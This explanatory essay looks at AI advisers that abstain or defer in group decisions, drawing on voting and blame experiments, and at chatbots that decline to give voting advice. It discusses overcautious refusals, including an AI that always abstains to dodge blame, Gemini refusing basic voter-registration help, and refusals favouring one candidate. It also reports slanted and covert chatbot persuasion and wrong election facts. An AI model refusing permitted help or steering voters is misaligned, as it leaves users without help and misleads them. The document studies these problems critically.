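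Some groups voted once. Others held a non-binding vote, saw the totals and then held a binding vote. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering. Each figure in the table comes from 50 votes in which the models knew the exact probabilities.

| Model | One vote | Two votes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% right | 88% right |
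| GPT-4o | 50% right | 48% right |

Both models were right every time under either procedure when the impressions were easy to interpret, with qualified candidates making a good impression 80% of the time and unqualified ones 20%.

In the harder version, the first vote gives the group nearly all the information it needs. If everyone votes honestly, a qualified candidate would get about 31 votes on average and an unqualified one about 24. The formula in Han and colleagues' paper sets the threshold at 27.6, so the voters should hire with 28 or more votes and reject with 27 or fewer, even though 27 is a clear majority. This rule would be right about 90% of the time. DeepSeek R1's 88% is almost as good as possible, while GPT-4o gained nothing from seeing the totals.

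DeepSeek R1 could interpret votes it had seen, but with a single vote it did little better than chance. To do well in a single vote, a voter has to imagine how the others would have voted if her own vote decided the outcome. This is hard even in theory. Han and colleagues prove that in many such cases, the single vote has no equilibrium in which all like-minded voters follow the same simple rule. The two models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Han and colleagues expect better reasoning to make two-round voting more effective.

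The second vote helped because the first had recorded each copy's separate evidence. The experimenters had drawn the 40 copies' impressions independently at random. If the copies had all read the same job application, they would instead have shared its misleading details, and a first vote could not have revealed them.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test of strategic voting, made up of 600 small elections in which a model is given its own preferences, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots. A program checks every ballot the model could cast and finds those that would bring about a result it prefers. The test can therefore distinguish a model that misses a useful strategic vote from one that votes strategically when this gains nothing. The paper reports no results for any language model.

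That test concerns voters who want different outcomes and know how the others voted. The same method would work for the swing voter's curse, where voters cannot see the other ballots, because the best choice can still be calculated. A developer could give a model the role of one of the two weak members in the three-member committee with a 90% expert. A model that could solve the problem would vote or abstain depending on what the other weak member does, while one that had only learned to defer to experts would always abstain.

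## Who is responsible when an adviser withholds

An AI that always abstains when an expert is present never votes for a wrong decision, so it attracts little blame whether or not its abstention helped. To find out whether it helped, we have to compare the group's accuracy with and without the AI's recommendation.

### A better judge, an equal one and nobody

Suppose an AI and an engineer each have one vote on the pump supplier, and a coin toss settles disagreements. The AI is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of the engineer's. If both vote, the group's accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies. So the group is more accurate if the AI abstains exactly when the engineer is right more than 60% of the time.

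| Engineer's accuracy | Group accuracy if the AI votes | Group accuracy if it abstains | Engineer votes for a wrong decision if the AI votes | Engineer votes for a wrong decision if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 7% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 28% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 35% | 50% |

In the first row, the AI leaves the decision to a better judge. In the second, the engineer knows no more than the AI. The group is wrong as often as before, but the engineer now has to answer for all of its mistakes. This is a responsibility shift, and so is the third row, where the group also becomes less accurate. The engineer is more exposed to blame in every row, so we can't tell from a change in blame whether the abstention helped.

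A developer who makes a system abstain out of sincere caution can still cause a responsibility shift, because the definition doesn't depend on motives. Hanna (2009) argues in *An Argument for Voting Abstention* that people should not exercise their rights badly, and therefore should not vote when they can only vote badly. But whether a vote is bad in this sense depends on who would decide without it. The AI's vote does harm when added to that of the engineer who is right 90% of the time, but helps when the engineer is guessing.

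The worst case is a group in which everyone abstains because each member expects somebody else to know. If all seven members of the hospital committee did this, a coin toss would choose the supplier and be right 50% of the time. A single vote would have raised that to 65%, and seven votes to 80.0%. Any member who foresaw universal abstention would vote, so it is not an equilibrium and happens only if members are wrong about what the others will do.

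### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for how responsible one person is for a group's decision. Let *N* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action alone. The person's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (N + 1).

If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before a given voter's switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, any one of the six who voted for the winner could have reversed the result by switching, so each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. Six people can each be fully responsible, so the degrees don't add up to a fixed total.

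*Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) points out that being pivotal means something slightly different when the voter's alternative is abstaining rather than switching sides. In the 6-to-5 vote, a winning voter who switched sides would have reversed the result, but one who stayed home would only have created a tie.

We can extend the formula to an abstainer. Suppose the hospital's seven members vote four to three for a new supplier, and the AI, which has the eighth vote, abstains. The current supplier is better, and a tie would have kept it. The AI could have produced that tie by voting for the current supplier, so its abstention has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as each of the four votes for the new supplier. If the members had voted seven to zero, three of them would have had to switch before the AI's vote could change the result, so its degree would be 1/4.

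An influential AI has a higher degree of responsibility for staying silent than one that people would have ignored. Suppose all seven members vote for the worse supplier, and the AI would have recommended the better one. If four members would have followed the recommendation, the AI's degree of responsibility is 1. If only two would have, two others would also have had to switch to change the result, so the degree is 1/3.

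These calculations use hindsight, since they depend on which supplier was better, and the AI did not know that. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

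Blame can also depend on what someone should have known. A doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects is blameless judged by his own beliefs, but may bear a lot of blame if the effects are well documented. Similarly, a developer that never measured what happens when its system withholds a recommendation can't use ignorance as an excuse.

### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, define responsibility by three conditions instead of a number. A person is responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, if their action contributed to the outcome, and if they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. An action contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.

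By this test, an abstention can contribute to an outcome. Four votes out of eight for the worse supplier don't guarantee that it wins, because the other four voters could oppose it. If one of those four abstains, the worse supplier is guaranteed to win.

The third condition has an odd consequence for the AI with 55% accuracy. If it abstains, it contributes to every mistake the committee makes, which is 20.0% of decisions. If it votes, the committee makes mistakes in 22.0% of decisions, but the AI contributes only when it also votes for the wrong supplier, which happens in 15.0% of decisions. Voting is therefore the AI's best way to avoid contributing to a mistake, even though it makes mistakes more common. An adviser who wants to avoid contributing to mistakes may have to act differently from one who wants the group to be right.

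A *responsibility void* is an outcome for which no individual is responsible. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to specify which of two places. They guess differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had an option that was less likely to fail.

Voids can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief. If each committee member abstained because they had good reason to be certain that a colleague knew the answer and would vote, none of them would be responsible for the resulting coin toss. Braham and van Hees consider such cases too peculiar to worry about in committees. Such cases may be more common among copies of one AI model, which can all have the same false belief.

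Philosophers disagree about how often responsibility voids occur. Much of the debate concerns committees that vote separately on connected questions and then combine the answers, which can produce a decision that every member opposes. Philip Pettit argued that nobody is responsible for such a decision. Braham and van Hees reply that members could have prevented it by voting strategically. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte agree with them about that case if untruthful voting is acceptable, but find that voids can still arise under similar procedures.

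Braham and van Hees also prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes and no single person can force any of them, either responsibility voids are possible or different people can be responsible for different features of the result. Only giving one person the whole decision guarantees that responsibility is never missing or divided in this way.

### Whom people punish after a decision is delegated

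In practice, people may assign blame by simpler rules. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this with students in Zurich who played in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, give 9 points each to the first two players and 1 each to the other two, or leave the choice to the second player, who had the same financial interest. One of the other two could then give up 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

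| What happened | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated and the second chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated and the second chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| First player rolled a die, which gave the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds. Other participants could delegate to a die, which reduced the punishment less, perhaps because a die cannot be punished.

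First players seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when punishment was impossible, compared with 56% when it was possible. Those who delegated also earned the most, 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other participants played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the people it hurt did not start punishing it more.

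Bartling and Fischbacher propose a third measure of responsibility, based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Delegating barely raised that probability in the experiment, because second players chose the unfair split about as often as it occurred overall. By this measure, a first player who delegated bears about 2% of the responsibility. But first players who delegated received a quarter of the punishment, so people did hold them partly responsible for giving up the chance to be fair.

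This measure is the closest of the three to the comparison of group accuracy. The AI with 55% accuracy lowers the probability of a mistake by abstaining, so it has no responsibility for the mistakes that remain. Suppose instead that a weak committee has seven members who are each right 55% of the time on their own, and who all follow an AI that is right 70% of the time. If the AI nearly always speaks but is silent this time, the probability of a mistake rises from 30% to 39.2%. If a mistake follows, the AI's share of the responsibility is 9.2/70, or 13%. But an AI that was always silent would have no share, because everyone would already expect its silence. To detect a responsibility shift, we must compare the silent AI with one that speaks, even if the actual AI never does.

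Shifting blame has limits. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and there was room to shift blame, people punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more.

### Pivotal votes and diffused responsibility

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) studied voting instead of delegation in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*. They divided 144 participants into groups of six. In each group, three members voted publicly, one after another, either to give all six members 5 points each or to give the voters 9 each and the others 1 each. One of the other three could then punish the voters.

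When the unequal split won, the voter who completed the majority for it lost 2.12 points on average. Those who voted for it earlier lost 1.72, those who voted for it later lost 0.86, and those who voted against it lost 0.15.

Some voters avoided casting the deciding vote. Forty-three voters always chose the unequal split when they voted last and their vote was decisive. When they voted second, after the first voter had voted for the unequal split, nine of them voted against it and left the decision to the third voter. This strategy yielded 7.75 points on average, compared with 7.10 for casting the deciding vote themselves.

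The extra punishment for being pivotal may not be reliable. Kraus (2023), in *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, could not replicate it and found that punishment depended on how unkind the voter's choice was. Even in the original experiment, the unkindness of a vote explained twice as much of the variation in punishment as whether it was pivotal. It is safer to conclude that people punish those who visibly chose the bad outcome. Nobody could abstain in the original experiment, so it did not test whether abstainers would be punished as little as those who voted against the bad outcome. If abstainers are punished lightly, a voter who fears blame has most reason to abstain when the vote is close, which is also when good evidence is most useful.

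People also behave differently when they think their own choice hardly matters. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a laboratory mouse. The mice would all have been killed without the experiment. When people decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. When they decided in groups of eight, and a single acceptance would kill all eight mice, 58.6% took it, including at least one person in every group, so all of those mice were killed.

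In the researchers' model, a person who thinks about consequences multiplies the moral harm of the deaths by the chance of being pivotal, then compares the result with the value of €10. Someone who puts that chance at 50% refuses the money only if the harm is more than twice the money's value, and at 10% it must be more than ten times. Participants who thought they were less likely to be pivotal did accept more often. The median estimate was about 10%, but at the observed acceptance rate, the chance that all seven others would refuse was only about 0.2%. If people had known this, even more of them might have taken the money.

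The researchers found the same pattern when the alternative to taking €10 was a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided in sequence, hardly anyone donated after learning that an earlier person had taken the money.

A developer could likewise reason that adding one more careful AI to a panel will make no difference. But saving the mice in Falk and colleagues' experiment required everyone to refuse, whereas a warning from one AI may be enough to prevent a mistake. A panel on which every AI stays silent is closer to the *bystander effect*, in which people who could help leave it to others. Falk and colleagues distinguish their experiment from that effect because a bystander who decides to help knows the help will arrive.

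### Reputation and unanimity

Fear of blame can silence an adviser, but concern for reputation can also make one speak with too much confidence. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested Visser and Swank's model of this overconfidence. In the model, two committee members decide whether to approve a risky project. An able member always receives the right signal and a less able one receives a random signal, so conflicting signals prove that at least one member is less able.

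If the committee approves the project only when both signals are good, approval shows that the members agreed. If each member has a 50% chance of being able, outsiders should raise that estimate to 60% after an approval and lower it to 45% after a rejection. Members who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes approve a project despite conflicting signals. They will also express the same confidence in public whether or not they agreed in private.

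The laboratory evidence for this is mixed. Evaluators thought more highly of committees that approved the project and of members who expressed more confidence. But committees whose pay depended on these evaluations were no more likely than other committees to approve a project when their signals conflicted, and about half of their members made statements that varied with the signals they had received. Rewarding confidence therefore did not lead to worse decisions in this experiment. Renes and Visser also describe an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which making a committee's discussions public reduced the exchange of information and made members less willing to change their minds.

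An AI developer faces similar pressures. Regardless of whether a recommendation would help, the developer has reason to discourage "I don't know" because some customers prefer confident answers, and to encourage silence on sensitive questions because answering could bring complaints.

One possible remedy is to require unanimity. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) argue in *The Value of Consensus* that this can help when members face personal consequences for how they vote, although theorists have usually considered it a poor way to combine evidence. For example, an expert on a drug committee may want a good drug approved but not want to have voted for it if it turns out to have severe side effects. Under majority rule, she can encourage the others to approve it and then vote against it herself.

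In their experiment, an estimated 20% to 26% of participants followed a strategy of this kind under majority rule. When the group had to reach a consensus, the estimate fell to zero, and members reported their evidence more truthfully and made better decisions. Breitmoser and Valasek argue that this happened because consensus makes all members equally responsible. Similarly, by Chockler and Halpern's formula, if seven members approve a drug, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/4 under majority rule but 1 if approval must be unanimous. A group that includes an AI would also have to decide whether an abstention blocks a unanimous decision. If it doesn't, the AI can still abstain to avoid the responsibility that the rule is meant to spread.

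### When an AI leaves cases to people

None of these experiments included an AI that defers. Their results suggest that people would mainly blame the person who made the final decision, but they come mostly from studies of selfish choices, and people may blame someone less for an honest mistake made after an AI defers.

We know more about how deferral affects the decisions themselves. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, clinicians missed more necessary treatments when the AI deferred. A hospital would record these as the clinicians' mistakes, although the way the AI deferred may have caused some of them.

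Deferral can also make a person's record look worse even though their work has not changed. Suppose a radiologist reads 95% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones correctly, and four-fifths of all scans are easy. She is right 90% of the time overall. If an AI takes over the easy scans, her recorded accuracy falls to 70%, while the AI's record contains only easy cases. A fair comparison would test both on the same scans.

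The number of cases sent to people also matters. If Kohli's panel of nine models answers only when at least eight agree, half of the questions go to people. With 1,000 questions, reviewing that half at three minutes each takes 25 hours. If the reviewers are right 65% of the time, the combined system is right about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel alone. But if the workload makes them hurry and their accuracy falls to 55%, the combined system is right only about 71% of the time. The deferral rule, which helped when reviewers were rested, has then become a responsibility shift, even though the AI is unchanged.

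Better AI reduces this burden, but it also reduces the benefit of each review. The fact-checking predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol imply nearly fifty human reviews for each additional correct answer. At that rate, reviewers might reasonably ask whether their role is to take responsibility for the answers rather than to improve them.

Deferral can also relieve people of blame. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, when the adviser answers "don't know," the doctor can't be blamed for ignoring a recommendation, because there isn't one.

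### Giving the decision to an accountable person

A hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy so that an accountable person makes the decision. If an AI cannot meet Braham and van Hees's first condition, it cannot be responsible for what it decides. Unless its developer or the hospital is responsible instead, there is a responsibility void. Braham and van Hees argue that voids are dangerous because they let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal. People who know they will be responsible have a reason to prevent the harm from happening again.

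This argument can justify some decisions that count as responsibility shifts, but only if the person can actually exercise the responsibility. Someone who must approve 500 cases in a day, with no time to examine them, may have no reasonable alternative to approving them, and so may not meet Braham and van Hees's third condition for responsibility. Giving that person the final decision means someone can be blamed, but it doesn't make anyone responsible.

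The future benefit must also outweigh the extra mistakes made in the meantime. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and an accountable doctor 80%, so she makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. If the hospital learns from her mistakes and her accuracy rises by two points a year, she overtakes the AI in the fourth year and makes up for the earlier extra mistakes by the end of the sixth. If the hospital learns nothing, or the AI improves just as fast, she never catches up. A hospital that defends deferral in this way should therefore measure whether its decisions are improving.

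Even when these conditions hold, they only justify giving the doctor the final decision. She can hear the AI's opinion and remain accountable, so withholding it requires separate evidence that it would make her decisions worse. The AI's opinion did make decisions worse for people judging the Serengeti photographs, but not for the fact-checkers.

The argument for accountability is stronger when no fact makes one option correct. A choice between two suppliers may depend partly on how the hospital values local jobs against lower prices. Withholding a recommendation on that part of the question doesn't make the decision less accurate, and the people who will answer for the choice have a better claim to make it. The AI can still report the prices and failure rates.

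## Chatbots that decline to give voting advice

Voters, like a hospital choosing between suppliers, have to consider both facts, such as what each candidate has done and promised, and values, such as how much lower taxes matter compared with better schools. The main AI companies train their chatbots to avoid taking sides, so elections are the clearest case of a widely used AI withholding recommendations.

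### The companies' written policies

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as objective by default, with the user in control. The policy bans political advertising and mass-produced campaign messages. On 20 October, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI updated it, mainly to announce official voting information and live results. The policy does not explain what ChatGPT should do if a user insists that it name a candidate.

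Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) calls for balanced answers that help people reach their own conclusions, but it doesn't explicitly ban naming a candidate. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), Google promises information on polling places, deadlines and results, and doesn't mention recommendations.

In 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini would not even explain how to register to vote in the UK, and sent Tech Monitor to Google Search instead. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini was answering election questions again by June 2026. Bernard adds that OpenAI and Anthropic count a refusal to discuss some political topics as a fault when they measure bias. The companies therefore want their chatbots to talk about politics without steering anyone.

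### How often chatbots decline

Whether a chatbot declines depends heavily on the wording of the question. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the marketing company Evertune, reports that none of six AI products named a candidate when asked "who should I vote for" in August 2026. A few months earlier, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the "best candidates" in Brazil's presidential election. All three ranked the candidates, although the country's electoral court had just forbidden chatbots to do so even at a user's request. One of ChatGPT's two top choices had already ruled out running, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

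*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an NPR test of how five chatbots responded to follow-up questions before the midterms. NPR reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the voter was in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. Only Gemini kept declining. OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought such answers and did not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic replied that Claude's lists responded to criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's instructions for such requests.

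None of the chatbots gave the independent a list. The test was small, but if the pattern is general, chatbots stop refusing when party loyalty already settles most of a person's choices, but keep refusing people who have less to guide them. Refusals that are so easily overcome may also partly serve to shift responsibility, because the company can point to them while many users still get a recommendation.

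Few chatbot conversations include a request for voting advice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, included a request for a voting recommendation. But a voter needs to ask only once. At that rate, if people have ten conversations a week, about one user in a thousand asks in any given week, and probably more do just before an election.

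### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested what happens when chatbots do give voting advice. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online questionnaires that match voters with parties. According to Euronews (2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked them for voting advice.

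Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%. D66, the SP, the VVD and the PvdD came first much less often. The chatbots almost never chose the BBB, the CDA, the SGP or DENK, even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties.

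Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* compares the 56% with opinion polls, which gave the two leading parties just over a third of the vote. That comparison understates the chatbots' error, because the test used profiles for every party rather than a sample of voters. If the profiles were spread evenly over the 15 parties in parliament, and each fitted its own party best, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the right answer for only about 13% of them. At least 43% of the recommendations would then have been wrong.

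The questionnaires are an imperfect standard. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research finding that small choices about the questions, weights and similarity measure substantially changed the recommendations of Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid. Such choices could explain some of the disagreement between the chatbots and the Dutch questionnaires, but they are unlikely to explain why whole parties disappeared from the chatbots' recommendations. Outsiders can also check a questionnaire's method, but not a chatbot's.

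The authority urged voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked providers to prevent this use. It also argued that AI systems that give such advice should meet the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. In March 2026, it warned that chatbots were ignoring local parties before the municipal elections, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page. The October test used chatbots from 2025, and newer ones may match voters with parties better.

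### How far a chatbot moves voters

The harm from a slanted chatbot depends on how many votes it changes. Several large experiments from late 2025 suggested that it could change many. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side in an election. The shift reached about 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to the blog mundo1phone (2026). In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but they doubted that many people would choose such conversations outside a paid study.

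Velez and colleagues tested that doubt with 3,160 registered voters, who used a specially built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

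| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income, even though the researchers chose the topic because it comes up easily. People whose usual conversations offered more openings saw more arguments but were no more persuaded. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

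A voter who asks for a recommendation starts the conversation herself, unlike the people in the covert group, and she may have no firm view for the chatbot to overcome, especially in a local race. The chatbot might therefore influence her more than either result suggests, but the experiment did not test this.

The two results give a rough estimate of the effect on an election. In a May 2026 poll, 15% of US registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. If a chatbot moved all of them 21 points in the same direction, the overall result would shift by about three points, enough to decide a close race. If it moved them one point, the result would shift by 0.15 points. The 21-point figure is probably too high for a well-known candidate, since Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which people are unusually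 easy to persuade.

### When voters want different things

The common-interest models fit some races on a ballot fairly well. Nearly everyone wants a county treasurer who keeps honest accounts, so a voter who knows nothing about the candidates may help by leaving that race to others. As in Kim and Fey's model, she has much less reason to abstain in a race that is mainly about abortion or gun laws. If a chatbot declines to help and she leaves that race blank, her side loses a vote and the group's decision is no more accurate.

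Even when voters' values differ, we can ask whether each voter picks the candidate who suits her best, given her values and the facts, and whether the election produces the winner most voters would choose if fully informed. A chatbot can help individual voters choose better while making the election less likely to produce that winner.

Suppose 52% of voters would prefer candidate A if they knew all the facts, and 48% would prefer B. Without help, each voter has an 80% chance of picking the candidate who suits her. Then 15% of voters, drawn evenly from both sides, start following a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

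| | Share of these 15% who vote for the candidate who suits them | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| They decide without the chatbot | 80% | 51.2% |
| They follow it, and its mistakes are equally common on both sides | 90% | 51.3% |
| They follow it, and all its mistakes favour B | 90% | 49.8% |

In the last row, every follower is more likely to vote for the candidate who suits her, yet the candidate fewer voters would prefer wins the election. If about 13% of voters followed a chatbot with this slant, that would be enough to change the winner, because its mistakes all favour the same candidate, while voters' own mistakes largely cancel out. To justify voting advice, a developer therefore has to show both that it is usually right and that its mistakes don't favour one side. The Dutch chatbots would have failed the second test badly.

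Refusals can also be biased. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked AI models to estimate how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, and an older Anthropic model declined to answer for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. If a chatbot helps one candidate's supporters and turns the other's away, its refusals can affect an election's result in the same way as slanted answers.

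### What voters lose when a chatbot declines

Yamil Velez, who led the field experiment, argues that voting advice from AI has to be judged against the alternative, because most people won't spend hours researching local candidates. He was speaking to the New York Times, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Who should I vote for?* (2026). One voter in the article faced 61 candidates for governor of California. Another, in Maryland, had spent about 20 hours on his previous ballot and needed one hour with Claude. Both were pleased with the help, though this does not show that they chose well. David Rand, a Cornell professor who used AI to choose school board candidates, warns that chatbots tend to mirror the user's biases.

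People who get no answer from one chatbot can ask another. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI and cites a report that its chatbot, Grok, readily endorses candidates. If the most careful companies decline to give advice and their users move to a less careful one, the advice voters follow could get worse. These tests did not record what people did after a refusal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

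Other sources make mistakes too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false claims from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. A digital literacy expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

### Facts and arguments without a recommendation

A chatbot could leave out the recommendation and still explain the candidates' positions and the arguments for each. This respects the division between facts and values, and it is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic aim for. But the chatbot would still influence voters because, according to Rand, these systems persuade largely through clear explanations and factual claims.

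Velez and colleagues found evidence of this in a smaller experiment on the same platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture and others a balanced account of the benefits and drawbacks. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A chatbot that never names a candidate could presumably shift votes in the same way by choosing which facts to mention, so balancing the facts matters more than leaving out the recommendation.

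One way to limit that choice is to have the chatbot help people use an ordinary voting aid. In *Hi voter, I can assist you* (2024), Dutch researchers added a chatbot to a questionnaire so users could ask for help. Users found this version more useful than the plain questionnaire, felt better informed and gave fewer non-answers. A second study with 150 people had similar results. The match still comes from the questionnaire's published method, so outsiders can check it for slant. Neither study measured whether users ended up with parties that suited them better.

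Even a chatbot that gives only facts has to get them right. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products on practical questions about voting in October 2026, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on about a third of these questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers did part of the work through Claude's interface for programmers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. For questions like these, which have one right answer for everyone in a district, a link to the election office is safer than an answer from memory.
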